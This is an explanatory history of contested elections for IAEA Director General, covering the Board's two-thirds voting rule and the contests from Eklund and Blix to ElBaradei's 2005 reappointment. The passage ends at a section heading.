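# Contested elections of the IAEA Director General, from Hans Blix to Rafael Grossi

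## How is the IAEA's Director General chosen?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that began work in 1957 and has 182 member states. Its founding treaty, the Statute, requires it to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to check that states do not use nuclear material for military purposes. The inspections and accounting used for these checks are called safeguards. About 2,500 staff work under a Director General, who serves four-year terms and can stand again. Six people have held the post, and governments contested it in 1981, 1997, 2005, 2009 and 2019.

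### The Board of Governors

Two bodies of governments oversee the staff. In the General Conference, all member states meet once a year. The 35-member Board of Governors is the executive body. According to the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page, it generally meets five times a year, approves safeguards agreements, makes recommendations on the budget and appoints the Director General.

States join the Board in two ways under Article VI of the IAEA Statute. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced state in that region. This fills 13 of the Board's 35 seats. The General Conference elects states to the other 22 for two years. Twenty of these seats follow regional quotas: five for Latin America, four each for Western Europe and Africa, three for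 Eastern Europe, two for the Middle East and South Asia, and one each for South East Asia and the Pacific and for the Far East. The last two go to wider groupings of regions. An elected state cannot immediately run again for the same kind of seat, but a designated state can return every year.

Eleven of the Board's elected seats come up for election each September. Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026) reported that the 2026 seats went to Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden. A candidate who counts supporters on the Board in the summer may therefore face a rather different Board in the autumn.

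Governments on the Board also work through caucuses. The Group of 77 (G77) gathers the developing countries, and the Non-Aligned Movement overlaps with it. Western governments meet in the Western European and Others Group, and the Eastern European states have their own group. The caucuses share out the Board's three offices, a chairman and two vice-chairmen. The chairman consults governments about the candidates for Director General and runs the ballots. In June 1991 the Philippine Governor objected to the usual division of one officer for each of the three groups, because the G77 alone covered three regions. The addendum to the IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991) records his objection.

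### The two-thirds rule

Under Article VII.A of the IAEA Statute, the Director General "shall be appointed by the Board of Governors with the approval of ..." for a four-year term. The article does not specify the majority required. Under Article VI.E, which governs the Board's votes in general, the budget requires a two-thirds majority and everything else a simple majority, unless the Board decides that other questions also require two-thirds.

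Rule 36(b) of the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* requires a two-thirds majority to appoint the Director General, as it does for decisions on the budget. Because this requirement comes from the Board's own rules, governments could change it without amending the IAEA Statute. But a candidate's supporters could not do so with a bare majority, because Rule 36(e) requires two-thirds to amend or suspend a rule.

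Under Rule 38, the two-thirds majority is calculated from valid votes for or against, so a Governor who abstains does not count as voting. Public statements have sometimes blurred this. The IAEA (2019) announced that a candidate needed a two-thirds majority "in the 35-member" Board, as if the number were fixed. Taous Feroukhi, who chaired the Board in 2009, was more exact, referring to two-thirds of the members "expressing a preference" in footage from the UN Audiovisual Library's *IAEA / VOTE* (2009). American diplomats also took abstentions into account in a leaked cable, the US Mission to the UN in Vienna's *IAEA/March Board* (2009), where they put the target at 24 votes, assuming nobody abstained.

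A candidate wins if the votes in favor are at least twice the votes against.

| Votes cast for or against | Votes needed to win | Opponents needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 24 | 12 |
| 34 | 23 | 12 |
| 33 | 22 | 12 |
| 32 | 22 | 11 |
| 30 | 20 | 11 |

Abstentions can decide a close contest. As the number of votes cast drops from 35 to 33, the votes needed to win fall from 24 to 22, but 12 votes against are still enough to block a candidate. A candidate with 23 votes for and 12 against fails, with 65.7 per cent. If one of the 12 opponents abstains instead, the candidate wins with 67.6 per cent. A candidate with 24 supporters and 11 opponents still wins if two supporters abstain, at 22 to 11, but fails if a third does.

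Blocking a candidate is easier than appointing one, since twelve governments can stop an appointment without agreeing on anyone else. Miles Pomper used the same figure in *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* in 2005, writing that the United States needed at least 11 other members to keep the incumbent out. The regional quotas put twelve votes within reach of the developing countries too. Latin America, Africa, and the Middle East and South Asia together fill 11 elected seats, not counting the other regions or the designated members. Any broad caucus that holds together has something close to a veto, though it cannot appoint anyone alone.

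### From the call for nominations to the oath

Until 1991 the Board had no standing timetable for the appointment. The IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991) sets out the one it adopted that year. In September of the year before the appointment, the chair writes to all member states to announce that the term is ending and to invite nominations. The letter also states whether the incumbent is available for another term; if so, the incumbent counts as a candidate. Early the following year, the chair circulates the nominations and consults the Board privately. In June, the Board may appoint without a ballot if the consultations have produced agreement on one person. Otherwise, it must agree on how to vote.

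A vacancy can compress the process into weeks. Yukiya Amano died in office on 18 July 2019, the Board agreed its procedure on 1 August, and nominations closed on 5 September. Tariq Rauf (2019), who had worked in the office of two Directors General, described that procedure in detail in *The IAEA* and traced its method to the practice of 1997. Any member state may nominate a candidate, who need not be one of its own nationals. The candidates then present themselves at an informal meeting. The IAEA reported that in 2019 all member states could attend this meeting and question the candidates.

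The chair's consultations aim at consensus, and straw polls help to find it. These informal votes show each candidate's support. The IAEA (2019) described them as non-binding, but a government whose candidate polls badly has a reason to withdraw the candidate before the formal vote.

If no consensus emerges, the Board moves to secret ballots in closed session. Rauf set out the order:

1. Each member votes for one candidate. The candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and the Board votes again.
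2. When two candidates remain, the Board holds up to three more rounds between them.
3. If neither has reached two-thirds, a further round decides by simple majority which of them is the "leading candidate".
4. The Board holds a yes-or-no ballot on the leading candidate alone, in which members can also abstain. If that candidate fails, it holds the same ballot on the other.
5. If both fail, the slate is void. The chair calls for new nominations within two weeks, and governments may put the same people forward again, as some did after the deadlock of March 2009.

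Whenever a candidate reaches two-thirds in the rounds or in a yes-or-no ballot, the selection stops and the Board goes straight to the appointment.

The fourth step, a yes-or-no ballot on the leading candidate alone, changes what governments have to decide. In a round between two people, a member that prefers the weaker candidate naturally votes for that person, which counts against the stronger one. In the yes-or-no ballot, the member has to consider whether it can accept the leading candidate. It can give way by abstaining, which is easier than open support and still lowers the number of votes needed.

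Rauf objected to this part of the procedure. He argued that one of two candidates will nearly always be ahead, so singling out a "leading candidate" means little, and that a separate vote on that person invites governments to buy the missing votes. The inducements he listed were vote swaps across international organisations, promises of senior posts, government loans and paid "technical visits". In 2009 the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an oversight body, had reported similar allegations about elections across the UN system. Rauf proposed that the Board either run its final round without a break or dismiss the slate of candidates after three failed rounds. The American cable of 2009 shows that the Board planned an overnight pause before the yes-or-no ballot so that delegations could consult and ask their capitals for new instructions. Removing that break would probably make deadlocks more common,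 because delegations could also use the time to reach an honest compromise.

The secret ballot makes the bargains hard to trace. The chair announces the totals but not how each Governor voted, and Rule 42 bars Governors from explaining votes cast by secret ballot. Most of what outsiders know about individual votes comes from public endorsements, leaked cables and diplomats' talk.

The Board then makes the formal appointment in an open meeting, normally by acclamation, although it can hold one more secret yes-or-no ballot. The official record can therefore suggest more agreement than there was. Rafael Grossi won the last closed ballot of 2019 by 24 votes to 10, as NucNet's *Agency Announces Argentina's Rafael Grossi as New Director General* (2019) reported. The Board then appointed him by acclamation in the open meeting, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints its sixth director general*.

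Under Article V of the Statute, the General Conference makes the final decision by a simple majority of members present and voting. It can accept or refuse the Board's choice but cannot name someone else. Its resolutions are brief. The IAEA's *Approval of the Appointment of the Director General* (1997) approves Mohamed ElBaradei and gives the dates of his term in a single sentence. In 2019 the Conference met in special session on 2 December so that Grossi could start the next day. The new Director General swears an oath of office before the Conference.

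### What the post is worth to governments

The Director General reports to the Board on whether states keep their safeguards obligations, and much depends on how those reports are worded. In the years before 2005, some Western officials wanted ElBaradei to state that Iran's violations warranted a finding of non-compliance by the Board, which would have sent the case to the UN Security Council and opened the way to sanctions. He declined, and they held it against him. Grossi was criticised by Iran instead. Before Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, he had repeatedly stated that he could not be sure Iran's enrichment programme was entirely peaceful. The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026) reports that Iran accused him of giving Israel an excuse.

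Article VII.B also makes the Director General responsible for appointing the staff, including the deputies who run the departments. Governments want their nationals in those posts. In November 2026 Grossi wrote to the Board that he proposed to make Alexei Ferapontov, a senior official of Russia's nuclear regulator, one of his deputies. Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov over the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and its foreign minister demanded that Grossi withdraw the proposal. La Nación's *Polémica en plena carrera por la ONU* (2026) reported Grossi's reply that this was a personnel matter within his powers. Six days later Russia's mission in Vienna announced that Grossi had appointed Ferapontov, but YAC News' *Grossi names sanctioned Russian regulator as IAEA deputy* (2026) reported that the IAEA had not confirmed it.

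The Director General also speaks publicly for the agency and can use that position to take on a diplomatic role. Grossi negotiated with Tehran and got a team of inspectors stationed at Zaporizhzhia. The Sunday Times' *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026) described the Zaporizhzhia deployment as his clearest success and reported critics' view that he had gone too far in seeking deals with Iran.

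The Director General works under the Board's authority and control, follows its regulations and has no vote in it. The Board and the Conference control the budget. The Board also decides what to do about a safeguards report. ElBaradei told *Arms Control Today* that he reported the facts and that a referral to the Security Council was a political judgement for member states. Article VII.F forbids the Director General to take instructions from any government and requires governments not to try to influence the office.

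According to Rauf, the Director General takes direction from the Board on policy, money and management, but not on safeguards findings, because in those he or she is judging states that sit on the Board. But in practice, an incumbent who wants another term needs two-thirds of the Board's votes, and nothing in the Statute stops a government from basing its vote on a report it disliked.

### The six Directors General

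| Director General | Nationality | In office | Manner of first appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling Cole | United States | 1957–1961 | Board appointment at the agency's founding |
| Sigvard Eklund | Sweden | 1961–1981 | Board appointment, with a preference for a neutral country |
| Hans Blix | Sweden | 1981–1997 | Board appointment after a deadlock |
| Mohamed ElBaradei | Egypt | 1997–2009 | Board appointment after a contest |
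| Yukiya Amano | Japan | 2009–2019 | Secret ballots in two attempts, then acclamation |
| Rafael Grossi | Argentina | since 2019 | Secret ballots, then acclamation |

Rauf attributed the choice of a Swede in 1961 to the Cold War, because after an American the next head was to come from a neutral country. Developing countries came to see the result as exclusion. In February 1991 the Philippine Governor told the Board that all three Directors General so far had come from two countries, although the General Conference had asked in 1981, 1985 and 1989 for particular consideration of candidates from developing areas. He blamed the designated members, who he thought were effectively permanent and could stop any major decision they disliked. He proposed a limit of two terms. France refused any limit, Poland saw no reason for one, and most Governors told the chairman that they did not want to restrict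 the Board. The 1991 timetable was the only part of the proposal that remained.

By March 2009 the sides had largely switched positions. The European Union, the United States and their partners asked for a two-term limit, while Russia opposed it and the Non-Aligned Movement wanted to discuss it only together with other matters, such as the distribution of senior posts. The Joint Inspection Unit recommended the limit again in 2012, but the Board had still not acted on it by 2019. Amano had promised during his campaign to serve no more than two terms, but he began a third in 2017 and the Board did not object.

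## How did the 1981 deadlock lead to Blix, and later to ElBaradei?

In 1981 the Board spent months trying to replace Sigvard Eklund, who was retiring after twenty years as Director General. Neither of the two leading candidates, a Filipino and a West German, could win a two-thirds majority. On the last day of the General Conference the Board appointed Hans Blix, a Swede who had entered the race late. Many developing countries had wanted the post to go to one of their own. This claim was not new, since several of them had joined the Soviet bloc in opposing Eklund's appointment in 1961. In 1981 they accepted Blix in return for resolutions on staff, money and the next appointment, but no candidate from a developing country got the post until Mohamed ElBaradei sixteen years later.

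### The dispute over Eklund in 1961

The Soviet Union already had a grievance when the 1961 appointment came up. In 1957 the United States had agreed that Harry Brynielsson, a Swedish scientist, should be the first Director General, but under pressure from Congress it changed its mind and pushed through an American, Sterling Cole. Oscar Quihillalt, the Argentine admiral who presided over the 1961 General Conference, and Carlos Büchler, who assisted him, give this account in the IAEA's *International Atomic Energy Agency*, a 1997 volume of personal reflections. Moscow went along with Cole but felt that his successor should come from a socialist country. It first proposed replacing the Director General with a "troika" headed by a Bulgarian. When that failed, it backed Ambassador Sudjarwo of Indonesia, the candidate of the Asian and African states.

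Western governments wanted Eklund. He had directed reactor development at Sweden's atomic energy company and had been secretary-general of the UN's 1958 conference on peaceful atomic energy in Geneva. In June 1961 the Board, which then had 23 members, turned down Sudjarwo by 13 votes to 8, with 2 abstentions. It then appointed Eklund by 17 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions. He had needed 14 votes. The Philippines and Thailand voted for both men. According to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Fifty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1961), the Philippine delegate explained that his government preferred someone from a developing country but also wanted the winner to have a large majority.

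Eklund still needed the General Conference's approval. On 3 October eleven states, including Indonesia, Ghana, Morocco, the United Arab Republic (Egypt) and Yugoslavia, submitted a rival resolution asking the Board to reconsider and propose a candidate everyone could accept.

Supporters of this resolution argued that a Westerner had held the post for four years and that it was another group's turn. Tunisia's delegate divided the members into Western, Eastern and uncommitted countries. According to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Fifty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1961), he wanted the Director General, the deputies and the whole secretariat to come from the three groups in rotation. Others added that the agency worked mainly for developing countries, and that someone from one of those countries would best understand their needs. They also complained that nobody had consulted them properly. Czechoslovakia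 objected that the Board had settled the matter in a single day in June, when it could have waited until September.

India's delegate, Homi Bhabha, objected on practical grounds. He thought well of Eklund and had abstained in the Board's vote on him, but he argued that no Director General could do the job without the confidence of the countries most advanced in atomic energy. The Soviet Union had made plain that it would not accept Eklund. Ghana and Morocco appealed to him to withdraw. But Bhabha's argument would let any nuclear power block a candidate by announcing in advance that it would not work with him. Canada's delegate refused to accept what he called an "irrational veto" of a qualified man.

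The Soviet delegate, Vassily Emelyanov, attacked Eklund personally, calling him a representative of NATO, although Sweden was neutral. He said Eklund had told him in Moscow that he would take the post only if both the United States and the Soviet Union supported him. He then read from a letter accusing Eklund of handing a Swedish atomic invention to a Briton. Brynielsson, now Sweden's delegate, replied that the Swedish authorities had investigated the charge and found it groundless.

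Eklund's supporters answered that ability mattered more than nationality. Argentina's delegate, speaking as the representative of a developing country, said he had compared the two candidates and found Eklund more suitable. Canada answered the complaint about consultation by pointing out that the Soviet Union and India had committed themselves to Sudjarwo early in the year without asking other governments. Both complaints had merit, since each side had settled on a candidate before seriously talking to the other. Emelyanov also pointed out an inconsistency in the West's position. It had accepted an administrator in 1957 but now insisted on a scientist, which in his view was a way of keeping out the Asian and African countries.

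The Conference voted twice by roll call, so the position of each government is known, as it never is for the Board's secret ballots.

| Vote of 3 October 1961 | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the nomination back to the Board | 22 | 42 | 3 |
| Approve Eklund | 46 | 16 | 6 |

After the first of these votes, Poland's delegate pointed out that Eklund would have failed if the Conference had needed two-thirds. He was right on those figures, since 42 of 64 is just under 66 per cent. But the opposition shrank when delegates voted on Eklund himself. Ethiopia and Senegal, which had supported the rival resolution, now voted for him, while Burma, Ceylon, Iraq, Morocco and the United Arab Republic abstained. Senegal's delegate explained that he had first voted in solidarity with the Asian and African countries, then voted for Eklund to spare the agency a year without a head.

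Of the 16 votes against Eklund, ten came from Cuba and the communist states of Eastern Europe other than Yugoslavia. The other six came from Afghanistan, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Tunisia and Yugoslavia. Every participating Latin American state except Cuba voted with the West both times, as did Iran, Pakistan, the Philippines and Thailand. Developing countries did not form a bloc in 1961, and the governments that spoke on their behalf could not secure their votes.

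When Eklund came to take his oath on 6 October, Emelyanov led a walkout and announced that he would neither speak to the new Director General nor answer his letters. But Eklund soon had a working relationship with Moscow, which supported him in three successive re-elections, according to Quihillalt and Büchler. Opponents had predicted that a contested appointment would paralyse the agency, but it did not, and the governments that had imposed Eklund on a superpower suffered few consequences.

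### A different Board

At the 1961 Conference, Morocco's delegate had warned that more African countries would soon be independent and that the majority in UN bodies might shift. If the new majority voted as mechanically as the West was voting in 1961, he said, the West would accuse it of refusing to cooperate.

Twenty years later this had come half true on the Board. Two amendments to the Statute had enlarged it from 23 members to 25 and then, in 1973, to 34, its size in 1981. China's entry later brought it to 35. According to an essay in the same volume by Reinhard Loosch, West Germany's Governor from 1972 to 1992, developing countries in the Group of 77 held 18 seats and the industrial democracies of the OECD held 12, which leaves 4 for the rest, mainly the Soviet bloc. If all 34 members voted, 23 votes were needed to appoint a candidate and 12 could block one. The developing countries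 could block anyone if they voted together, but they needed five more votes to appoint someone. The OECD countries had just enough votes to block a candidate and needed eleven more to appoint one.

These sums are valid only if groups vote together, and for a long time they had not. When Loosch joined the Board's meetings in 1973, he found that Governors spoke for themselves or their countries. Many were scientists who regarded the agency as a technical body. In early 1980 a senior Governor from a developing country asked the secretariat for a list of the agency's Group of 77 members. Neither the secretariat nor the group's chairman could supply one.

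The group had won its first clear victory in June 1977. Each year the Board gave a seat to the African state most advanced in nuclear technology, which had always been South Africa. That year the chairman proposed Egypt instead, because of apartheid. The OECD countries objected that the Statute set a technical test, which South Africa plainly met, but the Soviet bloc and the developing countries, except Chile, outvoted them. In 1980 the Board created a committee on the supply of nuclear materials, and the developing countries obtained two of the four places on its steering bureau. According to Loosch, this was the first time the agency had formally divided its members into political groups.

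The industrialised and developing countries also disagreed about how to fund technical assistance, such as training and equipment for poorer members. Industrialised countries paid for it through voluntary contributions, but developing countries wanted it in the regular budget, where payment was compulsory. When the industrialised countries refused, the developing countries demanded that assistance grow to match spending on safeguards, and they withheld their approval of the budget until it began to do so. Georges Le Guelte, a Frenchman who was secretary of the Board from 1978 to 1982, thought governments concluded from this that pressure close to blackmail worked better than negotiation.

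By then the developing countries had already lost two likely candidates for Director General. Akbar Etemad, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had unanimous support to chair the Board in 1978, and some people saw the chairmanship as a trial for the higher post. The unrest that led to the Iranian revolution ended his chances. Homi Sethna, the chairman of India's atomic energy commission, was president of the 1979 General Conference in New Delhi, where he broke with the custom of neutrality by voting in committee to reject the credentials of South Africa's delegate. Many delegates shared his view of apartheid, but Le Guelte recalls that a good number regretted that he had ruined any chance of becoming Director General.

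### Siazon against Haunschild

The campaign to succeed Eklund began in the autumn of 1980, a year before the decision. Governments nominated six people. Loosch counts two from Western Europe, two from the Far East, one from Latin America, and one from South East Asia and the Pacific. Four came from OECD countries and two from the Group of 77. The Soviet bloc nominated nobody.

Two of the six soon stood out. Domingo Siazon was the Philippine ambassador in Vienna and his country's Governor on the Board. Hans-Hilger Haunschild had been state secretary (the senior official) of West Germany's research ministry. Neither Loosch nor Le Guelte names the other four. One of them must have been a Latin American from the Group of 77, since no Latin American country belonged to the OECD at the time.

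At Siazon's suggestion, the Board held informal straw polls. According to Le Guelte, these persuaded every candidate except Siazon and Haunschild to drop out. Loosch writes that the polls settled little, and that the Board narrowed the field through formal ballots, removing the candidate with the fewest votes after each round. In both accounts, the contest came down to Siazon and Haunschild, and neither could win.

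Loosch gives the fullest figures for these ballots, although he does not say how many there were in all.

| Ballot in the Board, 1981 | Result |
|---|---|
| First formal ballot, six candidates | The four OECD candidates 23 together, the two from the Group of 77 10 together |
| Repeated ballots, Haunschild and Siazon | Ties, or scores between a low of 12 or 14 and a high of 18 |
| 26 September, first ballot | Blix 18, Siazon 15, one invalid |
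| 26 September, second ballot | Blix 23, Siazon 10, one invalid |

The deadlock lasted because each man, even on his worst ballot, had at least the 12 votes needed to block the other. No two successive ballots gave the same result, so some Governors were changing their votes, but never enough at once to elect either man.

It will probably never be known who voted for whom, because the ballots were secret and Loosch found Governors' private accounts to each other sketchy and unreliable. Judging by the totals, however, many votes crossed group lines. In the first formal ballot, the two candidates from the Group of 77 won only 10 votes although their group had 18, so at least eight of its members voted for neither. The four OECD candidates won 23 votes although their group had 12, so at least 11 of those votes came from elsewhere. Haunschild's best score of 18 also means that at least six Governors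 from outside the OECD voted for him. Siazon's best score equalled the Group of 77's 18 votes, but Loosch did not believe that all its members voted for Siazon. He attributed the score to passing support from other groups and to tactical votes that Governors could take back as soon as Siazon neared a two-thirds majority.

West Germany's record with the agency may also have hurt Haunschild. West Germany and Italy had negotiated for years over how the agency would inspect their nuclear plants, and the Board approved the agreement only in 1979. German officials and industry wanted as little inconvenience as possible, and their position led to sharp exchanges with both the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither author claims that this cost Haunschild votes, but it would help explain why Loosch had "more than reasonable doubts" that all the OECD Governors supported Haunschild. Loosch saw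 the contest from an unusual position, as a senior official in the ministry that Haunschild had run.

By June, when the Board normally appoints the Director General, its chairman was preparing to announce that consultations would continue through the summer. The announcement attracted little attention. Israel had bombed a research reactor in Iraq on 7 June, and the dispute over the attack dominated both the Board's meeting and the General Conference in September.

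### How Blix emerged

The Board reopened the contest to new candidates, and Blix, a lawyer and diplomat who had been Sweden's foreign minister, entered. In Loosch's account, the new list had only Blix and Siazon on it, and Haunschild, the German candidate, was out. Replacing Haunschild with Blix did not break the deadlock by itself, because the repeated ballots between Blix and Siazon had much the same results as the earlier ones.

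The chairman had been consulting Governors one at a time. Some Governors from the Group of 77 then proposed that the political groups negotiate with one another. Many on the Board disliked the idea because it would bring UN habits into an agency that had tried to keep them out, but they agreed, in Loosch's words, "more out of despair than enthusiasm". The Board set up a contact group with representatives of the developing countries, the Western countries and the Soviet bloc to find a package that would let the Board appoint someone in time.

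The developing countries were united on one half of this package, more posts for their nationals and more money for technical assistance, and the other groups gave ground. They remained divided on the appointment itself, and Siazon came no closer to two-thirds. The group could expect to gain from staff posts and assistance whichever members received them, but only one country would gain from a Filipino Director General, and the others had different levels of nuclear development and different alliances to consider. Loosch concluded that the developing countries had recognised this and decided to get what they could in return for accepting a candidate from the North.

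Time was short by the last week of September. Eklund's term ended on 30 November, and if the General Conference closed without a decision, governments would have to call a special session to approve whomever the Board later chose. In the middle of the week people noticed Blix, then a stranger to them, chatting amiably in the corridors of the Hofburg palace, where the Conference was meeting.

The two insiders give different accounts of the final day, Saturday 26 September. According to Loosch, the Conference adopted the resolutions on staff and assistance, and then the Board voted. Blix led by 18 votes to 15. After a short break the Board voted again, and he won by 23 to 10. One ballot was invalid in each round, so 33 votes counted and 22 were enough to win.

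In Le Guelte's account, a Governor asked for a special meeting late in the day, and the chairman proposed straw polls on three candidates, still including Haunschild. In the first poll, one candidate came within one vote of two-thirds, which most people took as a tribute to his energetic campaign. Blix passed two-thirds in the second. The Board then met formally, and Siazon, though plainly hurt by the result, proposed appointing Blix by acclamation.

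These accounts conflict. By Loosch's figures, Blix was four votes short in the first round and Siazon seven, so nobody came within one vote. Official papers do not settle the difference. The Board's resolution, printed in the IAEA's *Appointment of the Director General* (1981), records only that the Board appointed Blix for four years from 1 December. Loosch's numbers deserve more weight because he voted in the ballots and his figures for both rounds add up to the full Board of 34, while Le Guelte gives no totals. But Le Guelte was the Board's secretary, and his description of Siazon's gesture is compatible with a secret ballot followed by a formal appointment. Both men agree that there were two rounds that day and that Blix won the second.

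If Loosch's totals are right, a net five votes moved from Siazon to Blix during one short break. At least eight of the 18 Governors from the Group of 77 did not vote for Siazon in the second round. Even if every Governor from the OECD and the Soviet bloc voted for Blix, at least seven of his 23 votes came from developing countries.

The package alone cannot explain this movement, because by Loosch's own order of events the developing countries already had their resolutions on staff and assistance when the first ballot of the day ended 18 to 15. The other cause was probably the approaching end of the Conference. Siazon's supporters had no reason to wait for more with so little time left, and the package gave them something to show their capitals.

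### What the developing countries received

The third part of the bargain was a promise about the next appointment. In resolution 391, printed in the IAEA's *Appointment of the Director General* (1981), the General Conference noted that most member states were from developing areas and that every Director General so far had come from a developed one. It approved Blix and recommended that, in choosing the Director General after his term, the Board "give particular consideration" to qualified people from developing areas.

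The Board itself had written this text and sent it to the Conference with the appointment, so the governments that chose Blix agreed to the promise in the same document. However, the promise committed them to little. A recommendation does not bind the Board, which could give a candidate particular consideration and still reject him. Any Governor could also decide that a nominee did not meet the requirements of the office. The resolution set no limit on how often Blix could stand again.

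The Conference adopted the resolution without a vote and confirmed Blix by acclamation. The official date is 26 September, but according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1982), delegates had returned from a break at a quarter past midnight, so Blix took the oath on Sunday, 27 September.

Blix addressed the doubts about him directly, admitting that he was "another Swede" and that he lacked Eklund's scientific training, a handicap he said nobody could remedy. He promised to listen to large and small countries from East and West, North and South, and called technical assistance vital to developing countries. In 1961, Canada and others had defended Eklund on the ground that the agency now needed a scientist, but in 1981 Western governments accepted a lawyer.

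India's Sethna, whose own chances of becoming Director General had ended two years earlier, welcomed Blix and proposed the title of Director General Emeritus for Eklund. Eklund thanked the Governors for never refusing his proposals for senior staff. His courtesy also showed why developing countries cared who held the post. If the Board approved every name the Director General put forward, the effect of a resolution on senior posts depended largely on him.

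The promise on funding met objections the same evening. The Conference had asked the Board to ensure that technical assistance was funded through the regular budget or "comparably predictable and assured resources". The Soviet delegate, speaking also for seven allied delegations, said he would oppose any move to compulsory funding. The American delegate said his government could neither pay through the regular budget nor commit in advance to larger contributions. France added that the resolution did not change the Statute, which in its view did not provide for regular-budget funding. Pledges for 1982 stood at 8.1 million dollars, about half the target.

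Even so, the developing countries did fairly well out of the bargain over time. Spending on assistance rose until it matched the safeguards budget some years later, though annual budget fights had started that rise before Blix was appointed. Developing countries also got more staff posts, and by the 1990s Loosch thought they were content to have the Conference repeat its staffing resolution nearly every year and to watch the figures. Only the recommendation about the next Director General brought no early benefit.

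### Blix's three reappointments

Blix's first term ended in 1985, the occasion for which resolution 391 was written. The Board reappointed him by consensus that year and again in 1989 and 1993. The Group of 77 joined the consensus each time without much debate. In exchange, it asked for a new resolution with nearly the same wording as in 1981. The Conference agreed each time, which deferred the promise by another four years.

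Loosch found this quiet behaviour surprising. Part of the explanation is that Blix, in his first years, had been useful to the United States and acceptable to the Soviet Union, which made him hard to challenge. In September 1982 the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, and the United States stopped taking part in the agency and paying its contributions. Congress demanded that the Board certify Israel's full membership, but the Board had several hostile members and would not do so by resolution. Instead, Blix stated in his routine report to the Board in February 1983 that Israel remained a full member. The Czechoslovak chairman, Emil Keblúšek, announced that he took the report as accepted, and nobody objected. American payments resumed soon afterwards. Roger Kirk, the American representative in Vienna, who helped to arrange the procedure with Keblúšek and the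 Soviet ambassador, counted Blix's first-class diplomatic skills among the reasons it worked.

Blix also survived a failure that could have ended his tenure. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium while under the agency's safeguards. Critics outside the agency called for a different inspection system. In July 1991, Blix reported to the Board that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. The Board began to strengthen the system, and in 1993 it gave him a fourth term.

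Meanwhile the developing countries had fewer reasons to act together. Many had lost interest in nuclear power, so guaranteed supplies of fuel and technology mattered less to them. Most had accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The end of apartheid removed a cause that had united them since the 1970s. To challenge Blix, they would have had to agree on one candidate, which they had failed to do in 1981, and win more votes from outside the group against an incumbent whom both sides of the Cold War accepted. They could maintain their claim more easily by repeating the resolution.

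From 1985 to 1992, Siazon headed the UN Industrial Development Organization, which, like the IAEA, is based in Vienna.

### The opening of 1997

The developing countries did not pursue their claim in earnest until 1996, when Blix announced that he would not stand again. Loosch reported in 1997 that three of them nominated candidates without consulting one another. The group had made a similar mistake in 1981, when it put up two candidates and split its votes from the first ballot. Loosch adds that this time the group recovered and showed new solidarity.

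In 1997 the Board appointed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer and diplomat, who became the agency's first Director General from a developing country. The General Conference approved the appointment, and his term began on 1 December.

How ElBaradei became a candidate is less clear. Loosch does not name the three developing countries that made the early nominations, and the Conference's resolution of approval does not record who nominated ElBaradei or how the Board voted during the selection. These sources therefore do not show whether Egypt proposed him or first backed someone else. His nationality does not settle this, because a government may nominate a citizen of another country.

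Resolution 391 had asked the Board to consider someone like ElBaradei in 1985. It helped him in 1997 mainly because governments had repeated its wording for so long that few could openly dispute the principle. But the same wording had been in force at each of Blix's reappointments and had not affected them. The developing countries got the post once Blix left it and they had stopped dividing their support among several candidates.

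## Why did the campaign against ElBaradei fail in 2005?

In 2004 the United States set out to deny Mohamed ElBaradei a third term as Director General. To block him, it needed 11 other Board members to vote against him, and there are no reports that it found any. Nobody would stand against him, and America's closest allies refused to help. Many of them thought Washington wanted to punish him for disputing its claims about Iraq. In June 2005 the United States gave up, and the Board reappointed him by acclamation.

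### The quarrels over Iraq and Iran

The Bush administration had justified the invasion of Iraq partly by claiming that Saddam Hussein had revived his nuclear weapons programme. In March 2003, days before the war, ElBaradei reported that three months of inspections had found no evidence of such a revival (RFE/RL, *El-Baradei Set For Third Term As IAEA Chief*, 2005). Vice President Dick Cheney said on national television that ElBaradei was "frankly wrong" (Zunes, *El Baradei and the IAEA's Nobel Peace Prize*). After the war, American inspectors confirmed ElBaradei's finding.

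Iraq became a problem again in the last days of the 2004 U.S. presidential campaign, when an Iraqi letter to the IAEA became public. The letter reported that more than 340 tons of high explosives that the agency had been monitoring had disappeared. According to Pomper, Senator John Kerry repeatedly cited it as proof that President Bush had planned poorly for the aftermath of the invasion.

By then the two sides were also arguing about Iran, which had hidden nuclear work from the agency for nearly two decades. The United States was sure Iran wanted a bomb and pressed for the case to go to the UN Security Council. ElBaradei said it was not yet clear whether Iran did, and he declined to call for a finding of non-compliance. He supported the talks that Britain, France and Germany were holding with Tehran, during which Iran froze uranium enrichment.

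ElBaradei rejected the charge that he was soft. He told Weymouth (2005), in *Washington Post interview with ElBaradei*, that Iran had been a "black box" eighteen months earlier and that his inspectors now had a fairly good picture of its programme. He said Iran had clearly cheated in the past and that he had reported it. Some critics were outside the administration, including George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, who saw signs of "political trimming" in the agency's work. ElBaradei had left Chinese and Pakistani help to Iran out of a report to the Board, and had stated that no evidence linked Iran's undeclared activities to a weapons programme. *Rating ElBaradei* (2005), Arms Control Wonk's summary of Perkovich's article, noted that he put much of the blame on Washington's earlier treatment of the inspectors.

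### The case for a two-term limit

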